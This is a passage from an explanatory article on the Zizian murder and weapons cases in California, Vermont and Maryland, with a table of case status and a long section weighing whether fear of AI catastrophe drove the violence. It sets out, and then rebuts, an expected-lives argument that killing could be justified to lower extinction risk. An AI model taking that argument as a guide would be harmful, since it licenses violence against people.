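Snyder is charged with first-degree murder with special circumstances, California's term for features that make a murder punishable by death or life in prison without parole. These include lying in wait and killing a witness to prevent testimony. The district attorney, Krishna Abrams, said she would wait until after the preliminary hearing, where a judge considers whether the evidence justifies a trial, to decide whether to seek the death penalty. The governor suspended executions in 2019, but prosecutors may still seek death sentences.

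Lacy reported Snyder's plea in the spring of 2025 in *A Zizian follower pleads not guilty to murdering Vallejo landlord*. Snyder was awaiting trial that December, according to Courthouse News.

This case has the clearest alleged motive of all the cases, but Leatham and Dao were the ones who stood to gain if Lind could not testify. Snyder was 19 or 20 when they allegedly attacked Lind, and prosecutors have not accused him of taking part. A jury would want to know why he would have cared enough about their trial to kill for them.

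The publicly known links are indirect. Snyder had applied for a marriage licence in November 2024 with Youngblut, who had attended the same private school in Seattle. Autumn Russell, a rationalist friend of Bauckholt's who had never met Snyder in person, told Open Vallejo that he had contacted several of her friends, apparently to recruit them, and that he seemed to embrace Zizian ideas in his online posts. Snyder also dictated a letter from jail addressed to Yudkowsky. This is decent evidence that he sympathised with the circle's ideas, but much weaker evidence that he made any agreement with Leatham or Dao, who were both in custody.

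### The shooting in Vermont

On 20 January 2025, three days after Lind's death, Maland pulled over a car on Interstate 91 in Coventry, Vermont, near the Canadian border. Youngblut was driving, and Bauckholt, who owned the car, was the passenger. Prosecutors allege that Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at least two shots, and that Bauckholt also tried to draw a gun. At least one Border Patrol agent shot them both. Maland and Bauckholt died, and Youngblut survived with wounds.

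Federal agents had been watching the pair since 14 January, after a hotel worker in Lyndonville reported that they wore black tactical-style clothing and that one appeared to be carrying a gun openly. When agents approached them, the two said they had come to buy property and did not want to talk at length. After the shooting, investigators found ammunition, a helmet, night-vision equipment and walkie-talkies in the car, along with phones wrapped in aluminium foil, apparently to prevent tracking. None of this equipment shows what they were doing in Vermont.

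According to the official account, Maland stopped the car for an immigration check because a government database showed that Bauckholt's visa had expired. In fact, the visa was current. *'Substantial concerns'* (Keays, 2026) describes a filing in which Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, wrote that a federal agent had ordered Maland to make a "pretextual traffic stop" as soon as the car left a Walmart car park. In a pretextual stop, officers give one reason for pulling a driver over while they are investigating something else. Barth also questioned the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts.

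Even if Barth is right, a pretextual stop is not a defence to murder. The US Supreme Court held in Whren v. United States (1996) that a hidden purpose does not make a traffic stop unlawful if the officers had a valid reason for it. Even an unlawful stop does not entitle a driver to shoot. The filing could matter more to the officers' credibility, because the government's version of the shooting relies partly on what they say. It could also matter at sentencing, because in a federal capital case, after convicting a defendant, the jury decides separately whether to impose death and may consider circumstances that would not excuse the crime.

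Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and other federal charges, and prosecutors have given notice that they will seek the death penalty. On 28 September 2026 Judge Christina Reiss held the first hearing in more than a year. *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'* (Keays, 2026) reports that it was largely about discovery, the process by which the government shares its evidence with the defence. Reiss was worried that discovery was not moving efficiently enough and said she would hold regular hearings to monitor it. She told the lawyers to agree on a schedule for pretrial motions and set the next hearing for 23 November.

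### The arrests in Maryland

Less than a month after the Vermont shooting, a landowner in Frostburg, Maryland, reported that people were living in box trucks on his property. On 16 February 2025 police arrested LaSota and two associates, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank. The state charges against LaSota included trespassing, obstructing an officer and transporting firearms.

The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* reports that at a hearing in January 2026, before a state trial then due to begin on 9 February, the judge let the three defendants prepare their defence together. On her way into court, LaSota accused prosecutors of pressing them to commit perjury by accepting plea deals, and complained that the delays violated their right to a speedy trial. But the court postponed much of the hearing to 30 January after Zajko said she wanted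 to dismiss her lawyer.

Zajko also faces a federal charge in Vermont, where prosecutors accuse her of lying on her application to buy the gun used to kill Maland. This is the most concrete alleged link between the Maryland defendants and any of the deaths, but proving the charge would not show that she knew how Youngblut would use the gun.

LaSota's federal case is narrower still. A grand jury indicted her in June 2025 for possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive from justice, an offence that carries up to 15 years in prison, and she pleaded not guilty that November. To convict her, prosecutors must prove that she was a fugitive and had the weapons, but not that she was connected with anyone's death.

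In March 2026 LaSota's lawyer asked for a competence evaluation, saying that LaSota could not follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. The judge granted the request. Fenton reported that by November LaSota was to represent herself. This suggests that the judge now considers her competent, because a court may not try a defendant who isn't.

No prosecutor has charged LaSota with any of the killings.

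### Where the cases stand

| Case | Defendants | Main charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, November 2022 | Alexander Leatham, Suri Dao | Murder of Borhanian, attempted murder of Lind, aggravated mayhem; attempted escape (Leatham) | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko | Two counts of first-degree murder | Charged in June 2026; she denies the killings |
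| Vallejo, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | First-degree murder with special circumstances | Not-guilty plea; awaiting trial in December 2025 |
| Vermont, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland and other federal charges | Not-guilty plea; prosecutors seek death; hearing set for 23 November 2026 |
| Vermont, gun purchase | Michelle Zajko | Lying on a gun application | Federal charge |
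| Maryland, state court | LaSota, Zajko, Daniel Blank | Trespassing and gun charges, among others | Trial date of 9 February 2026 |
| Maryland, federal court | LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive | Not-guilty plea; representing herself |

### AI and motive in the court record

AI does not appear as a motive in any of these charges, or in any of the filings that reporters have described in detail. The phrase "anti-AI group" in Courthouse News is the reporter's own description of the Zizians, from an article on a hearing about Dao's health.

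AI could have mattered a great deal to some of the accused without appearing in any charge. Prosecutors do not usually have to prove a motive for murder, only what the accused did and intended. A prosecutor who can point to an eviction or an inconvenient witness as a motive has little reason to explain decision theory to a jury, and a complicated ideology could help the defence by raising doubts about the defendant's mental state.

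The fullest statements of belief in the court record come from Leatham. In motions in the 2019 protest case, she called a judge "evil" and wrote that she also had to prepare her defence for "the true justice system". At a hearing in February 2025, she chanted that the proceedings were a "show trial" intended to coordinate the genocide of transgender people. Open Vallejo found that her filings expressed devotion to veganism and advocated for her rights as a transgender woman. Its account of the filings does not mention AI. Open Vallejo suggests that others in the circle seem to share her beliefs. But she wrote the strangest passages in the months before a judge ordered an evaluation of her competence, so they are poor evidence of what anyone else believed.

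The court record so far also contains little about how the circle made decisions between 2022 and 2025, who paid for its travel and equipment, or what its members wrote to one another. Some of this may be in the evidence the government still has to share with Youngblut's lawyers. Private messages would matter most for judging LaSota's role, since being close to people accused of murder does not show that she told them to kill anyone.

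## Does belief in AI catastrophe help explain the violence?

AI is nearly absent from the court record, but it comes up in most of the commentary on the case. Some writers blame the violence on the belief that AI may kill everyone. Others blame the community where that belief was common, LaSota herself, or quarrels over rent, police and animals. Those quarrels can be explained without any theory about AI.

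### Stakes that make ordinary limits seem petty

Bokhari (2026) argues in *The rise of anti-tech terrorism* that belief in AI catastrophe helps explain the violence, writing that "apocalyptic logic licenses apocalyptic behavior." In his account, the Zizians apparently began by fearing that AI might wipe out humanity and ended by giving themselves permission to kill.

The logic he has in mind starts from the about eight billion people now alive. If killing one person lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, and someone who counted only expected lives would have to approve of the killing.

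LaSota called AI's threat to humanity "the most important problem in the world" on her blog, according to *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I.* (Beam, 2025) in the New York Times. She also wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

But the arithmetic could justify killing only if the killing made extinction less likely, and none of the four outsiders who died had any known connection with AI. The 2022 stabbing of Lind, a landlord, did nothing to make AI safe. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who was friendly with some of the circle, told Beam that they "totally jumped the shark" with that attack.

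Bokhari compares the Zizians with the man who attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026, but the comparison weakens his argument. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), a study for West Point's counterterrorism journal, reports that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Investigators say he carried a list of AI executives, board members and investors, and he had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. If the allegations are true, he chose a target that fit his belief about AI.

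Veilleux-Lepage argues that fear of extinction from AI can lead to violence when a person finds the threat credible and thinks no legitimate way of stopping it remains. He thinks such a person is likely to attack whatever might delay the technology, such as data centres, supply chains or key staff. LaSota's circle did think that MIRI and CFAR were corrupt, and some rationalists feared violence enough to hire security for their events. But prosecutors have not accused anyone from the circle of attacking AI researchers or laboratories.

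Writers on extremism have tended to classify the Zizians as anti-technology. NCITE's *The Zizians Explained* (2025), from a research centre of the US Department of Homeland Security, lists "opposition to artificial intelligence" among the group's beliefs. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* mentions the group alongside threats to data centres. But NCITE relied almost entirely on press reports, and the label fits badly. LaSota wanted powerful AI to benefit all sentient life. Byron's *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us* (2025) says the Zizians expected AI to rule over humanity and thought it was their job to make it benevolent. Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) describes the eradication of technology as the ultimate goal of anti-technology extremism, which it distinguishes from peaceful concern about existential risk. The Zizians hoped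 to steer AI, so they do not fit that description, even if some of them turned to violence for other reasons.

A subtler version of the argument can account for the odd choice of victims. Someone familiar with the Zizians told Ozy Brennan, for the essay in Asterisk, that the stakes of AI gave people a story in which they mattered and strange actions were justified. Every action took on so much meaning that small things came to seem as big as large ones, and a gunfight with the police might feel no more extraordinary than an argument about who washed the dishes.

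It is psychologically plausible that belief in AI catastrophe could make a rent dispute feel like part of a struggle over the future of the world. But this explanation would fit any other victims equally well, so the identities of those killed are not evidence for or against it.

### A community that produces high-demand groups

In *The Zizians and the Rationalist Death*, Read (2025) puts less weight on AI than on the kind of person the rationalists attract. LessWrong describes itself as a good place for people who are curious, change their minds when they hear a good argument, and are not afraid of weird conclusions. Read thinks each of these qualities is fine on its own, but argues that together they describe someone who feels inadequate, wants company and is "endlessly persuadable by sophistry". Such a person has given up the useful defence of dismissing an argument because it sounds nuts.

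Perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs have formed among the rationalists. Brennan's essay compares the Zizians with two of them to test a similar idea.

Leverage Research tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its staff drew charts of how a person's beliefs and goals connected, and practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to be truthful and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and break up. Researchers began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that could pass from one person to another, and over time many came to take the occult seriously. Eventually the organisation split into factions that fought each other with rituals. Read quotes a former employee who recalled group sessions of two to six hours spent identifying a demon that a rival group had supposedly planted.

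Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival, led by Brent Dill, with a philosophy based partly on a role-playing game. Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves, and he attributed every outsider's choice to a hidden motive. One former member told Brennan that this outlook did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs.

CFAR's 2018 apology concerned Dill, whom two former partners had accused of abuse, according to reporting quoted by Read. A CFAR committee largely cleared him of earlier claims and praised his unusual "agency" and his feeling of personal responsibility for heroic tasks. When people protested, CFAR called its response "terribly inadequate" and banned him from its events.

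The committee praised "agency", one of the qualities that Brennan thinks can become dangerous. Among rationalists it means pursuing a goal even when that requires unusual or rule-breaking behaviour. They also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies. Somebody with both qualities will act on a bad argument that most people would accept and then do nothing about. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists who distrust experts can end up relying on somebody else instead: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

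Brennan also blames the promises in the Sequences, the essays by Yudkowsky that founded the community. Readers could conclude that a method of thought would make them brilliant and happy and give them a role in saving humanity. These promises appeal most to people with serious problems, and many members of the damaging groups were mentally ill, out of work or barely able to pay for housing. Some had also lost their families' support because they were transgender. People with nowhere else to go find it harder to object to bad treatment or leave.

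Believing that AI is about to wipe out humanity makes these people's position worse, because an ordinary career can seem pointless and few people have the skills to work on AI safety. Brennan describes people who attach themselves to any project that might help, or who spend years trying to repair their own minds so they can be useful. One interviewee recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether taking the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades.

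The essay's most useful comparison is with Benton House, an early rationalist group house. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed. He believed in the cause so strongly that he told himself in the mornings that the entire future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. The people around him helped him learn real skills and become less depressed, and he now works as a programmer. Brennan concludes that being vulnerable and believing in the cause does not doom anyone, and that groups tend to stay healthy when they have practical work whose success outsiders can judge, and to go wrong when their members mostly analyse one another.

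These comparisons persuasively explain why high-demand groups form, but they do much less to explain killing. Leverage Research and Black Lotus drew on the same community, with the same ideas about AI, and neither left anyone dead. Brennan had no matched sample of groups outside the movement, and one interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Abuse and murder happen in many places, but people talk about them more when an elaborate philosophy is involved.

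Brennan blames the violence itself on decision theory, and argues that members stabbed Lind and fought the police because they believed one should always escalate when threatened, a view they had defended for years. Brennan concedes that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, since it has no former members. Danielson has since come forward as one, but left before the deaths. Read looked for the rule against surrender in LaSota's own writing and could not find it, and LaSota's claim in *Net Negative* is narrower. Even if Brennan is right, the belief that led to violence was about how to respond to threats, and a person could hold it without ever thinking about AI.

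### One leader, isolation and illness

Many rationalists prefer to blame LaSota. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, told Beam that she was a dangerous person who had latched on to the movement. He estimated a 55% chance that she would be leading a different cult if she had never discovered it. His estimate only partly excuses the movement, because it leaves a 45% chance that she would not be leading a cult without the rationalists.

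Yudkowsky told Beam that early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people, and that some who came turned out to be "genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible". Anna Salamon, CFAR's director, thought LaSota and her friends had come to the Bay Area hoping to be main characters in the story of AI and, when they found that they weren't, decided to be main characters anyway. SFist's *Suspect in Vallejo Murder Distances Himself From Zizian Cult* (2025) quotes her telling NBC in an interview that many young people "would have had OK lives" if they had not met LaSota's network.

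Salamon also made the best-known comparison with a doomsday cult. Some later summaries apply it to the Zizians' creed, but she was talking about the wider movement. She told Beam that the movement's rhetoric presents AI as something that will either solve every problem or kill everybody, and that this is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". As head of CFAR, she was criticizing her own side, and her remark supports the argument from high stakes more than the argument that LaSota was to blame.

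There is some evidence of LaSota's influence. According to Beam, LaSota's circle adopted an us-against-them outlook and set members against each other, and her blog listed categories of people who should be "airlocked", a video-game term for killing. Read reports that Zajko wrote a post describing how LaSota tried to persuade her to murder a mentor of LaSota's. The post would be direct evidence of incitement, but Read wrote in haste and gets Lind's first name wrong, so relying on his summary without seeing the post would be unwise. SFist, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, says LaSota was recorded on a jail call encouraging Dao to escape.

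Isolation probably increased whatever influence she had. Several people told Brennan that the main sign someone had become a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months and then appeared in a news story about a murder.

However, Danielson says the press has blamed LaSota for what other people did, and prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings. Zajko also rejects the idea of a leader who directs killers. "We aren't a murder cult," she wrote in her letter from jail, according to Dodds in *‘Zizian’ follower named ‘person of interest’ in her parents’ killing*.

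Mental illness is an even less certain explanation. Most people with a serious mental illness never attack anyone, and Yudkowsky's "crazy" is not a diagnosis. Courts have questioned whether some defendants are competent to stand trial, but only after arrest and often after months in jail, so their findings are weak evidence of anyone's state of mind on the day of a killing.

### Rent, police and revenge

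The killings also have more ordinary explanations. To Beam, they seemed to come less from ideology than from "a mix of revenge and mental health problems". Lind was trying to evict his tenants in 2022, and he was a witness against two of them in 2025. Beam notes that Michelle Zajko had blogged about "abuse" by her parents and might stand to inherit from them, though she denies killing them. The Vermont shooting began when armed officers stopped a car.

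The police response to a 2019 protest may also help explain the circle's hostility to the police. Read concludes from members' blogs that it radicalised them further. Someone who had gone to hand out pamphlets and met a SWAT team might fear the next encounter with armed officers, whatever they believed about AI.

These causes fit the victims and the dates far better than fear of extinction does, but they explain less well why anyone turned to violence. Landlords evict tenants and police stop cars every day, and hardly anyone responds with a sword or a gun. Snyder, who is charged with killing Lind, had not been one of his tenants.

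### The letter from jail

In February 2025, Snyder dictated a long letter from jail to the San Francisco Chronicle, addressed to Yudkowsky. SFist quotes much of it. Snyder swore that he was not one of LaSota's friends and that, as far as he knew, neither she nor her friends endorsed him. He called himself Yudkowsky's student and said the two had once discussed online one of Snyder's proofs, which later won a prize for AI alignment research.

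He mainly wanted to persuade Yudkowsky to stop eating animals. He wrote that Yudkowsky needed "a crisis of faith about whether animals are people" because "It is critical to saving the world." In his view, if Yudkowsky had accepted this earlier, he would have been more pessimistic about humanity and might not have started the AI arms race.

Yudkowsky refused to read it. "Audience should not be a reward for crime," he told the Chronicle. He said many people ask him to read their work and he is usually too busy or tired, so reading a criminal's writing first would insult them.

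Snyder was a prisoner awaiting trial when he wrote the letter to a man he admired, and he used it to argue about meat. SFist took the letter to suggest that veganism was his main motive. The letter shows that he cared deeply about animals, but he connected them with AI so closely that a reader can't cleanly separate the two. The letter also doesn't help explain the killing, and Snyder would not tell the Chronicle why he might have attacked Lind or whether anybody had told him to.

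Brennan writes that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest except through her blog, and Ian Leslie, discussing Brennan's essay, says the two never met. If so, she could not have controlled him through sleep deprivation or by cutting him off from his friends. Brennan concludes that the ideas were enough. But Snyder had applied to marry Youngblut two months before Lind's death, so someone else in the circle could have influenced him. LaSota's blog had other readers who harmed nobody, and it covered animals, AI and deterrence, so we can't tell from his reading it which idea, if any, moved him.

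### Many believers, few killers

If all of the roughly ten known members of the circle believed in AI catastrophe, that would tell us how common the belief is among violent people. To judge how dangerous the belief is, we need the share of believers who become violent, which is tiny. One CFAR reunion drew 180 people. Even if they had been the only believers in the world, the five people charged with murder would equal less than 3% of them.

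The real number of believers is far larger, and some are prominent AI researchers. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has publicly estimated a substantial probability of an AI takeover. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, has warned since 2023 that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. Serious concern about AI therefore does little to distinguish LaSota's circle from other people.

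Even if accused killers are a tiny share of rationalists, that share could be unusually high, because murder is rare in every group. The United States has roughly six homicides per 100,000 people a year. If the rationalist community has 5,000 members, five accused killers in the four years from 2022 to 2025 come to 25 per 100,000 a year, about four times the national rate. If it has 50,000, the figure is 2.5, less than half the national rate. The community has no membership list, so nobody can say which is closer. The five accused are also all linked to one circle, which makes them statistically more like one event than five, too few to estimate a rate reliably.

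The share of the group's violent members who believed in AI catastrophe is weak evidence that the belief led to violence. The group recruited from places where almost everyone worried about AI, so most members would have held this belief even if it had no effect on them. Many were also good at programming, but that doesn't suggest programming led to the deaths. The evidence about what the accused believed is also uneven. Snyder wrote about AI, and Leatham joined a protest whose pamphlet discussed it, but much less is public about the views of Dao, Youngblut and Zajko.

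None of this rules out the belief as a contributing cause. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. But researchers established that by comparing very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and no such comparison is possible here.

Belief in AI catastrophe contributed in one fairly clear way, by bringing these people together. LaSota moved to California because of AI, and the boats that brought the group to Lind's harbour were meant partly for people working on AI safety. Without the belief, the dispute in Vallejo would probably never have happened. But it probably wouldn't have happened without high Bay Area rents either, and the belief's role in bringing the group together doesn't show that it persuaded anyone to kill.

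A believer in AI catastrophe needs some further premise to justify violence. *Beyond Misuse* argues that someone could conclude from mainstream writing on AI safety, without distorting it, that AI is dangerous, that certain companies are responsible and that governments have failed. The person would then also have to believe that legitimate channels have closed and that it is up to them to act. Veilleux-Lepage warns against treating scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism, since this could make people feel that those channels have closed.

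Most people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe reject violence as a way to prevent it. The rationalists Beam interviewed thought even targeted violence, such as bombing data centres, would be counterproductive. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that many organisations concerned about AI have distanced themselves from violent protest. Brennan would like rationalists to talk more about "ethical injunctions", which are things a person should not do even with a really good argument for doing them, such as murder.
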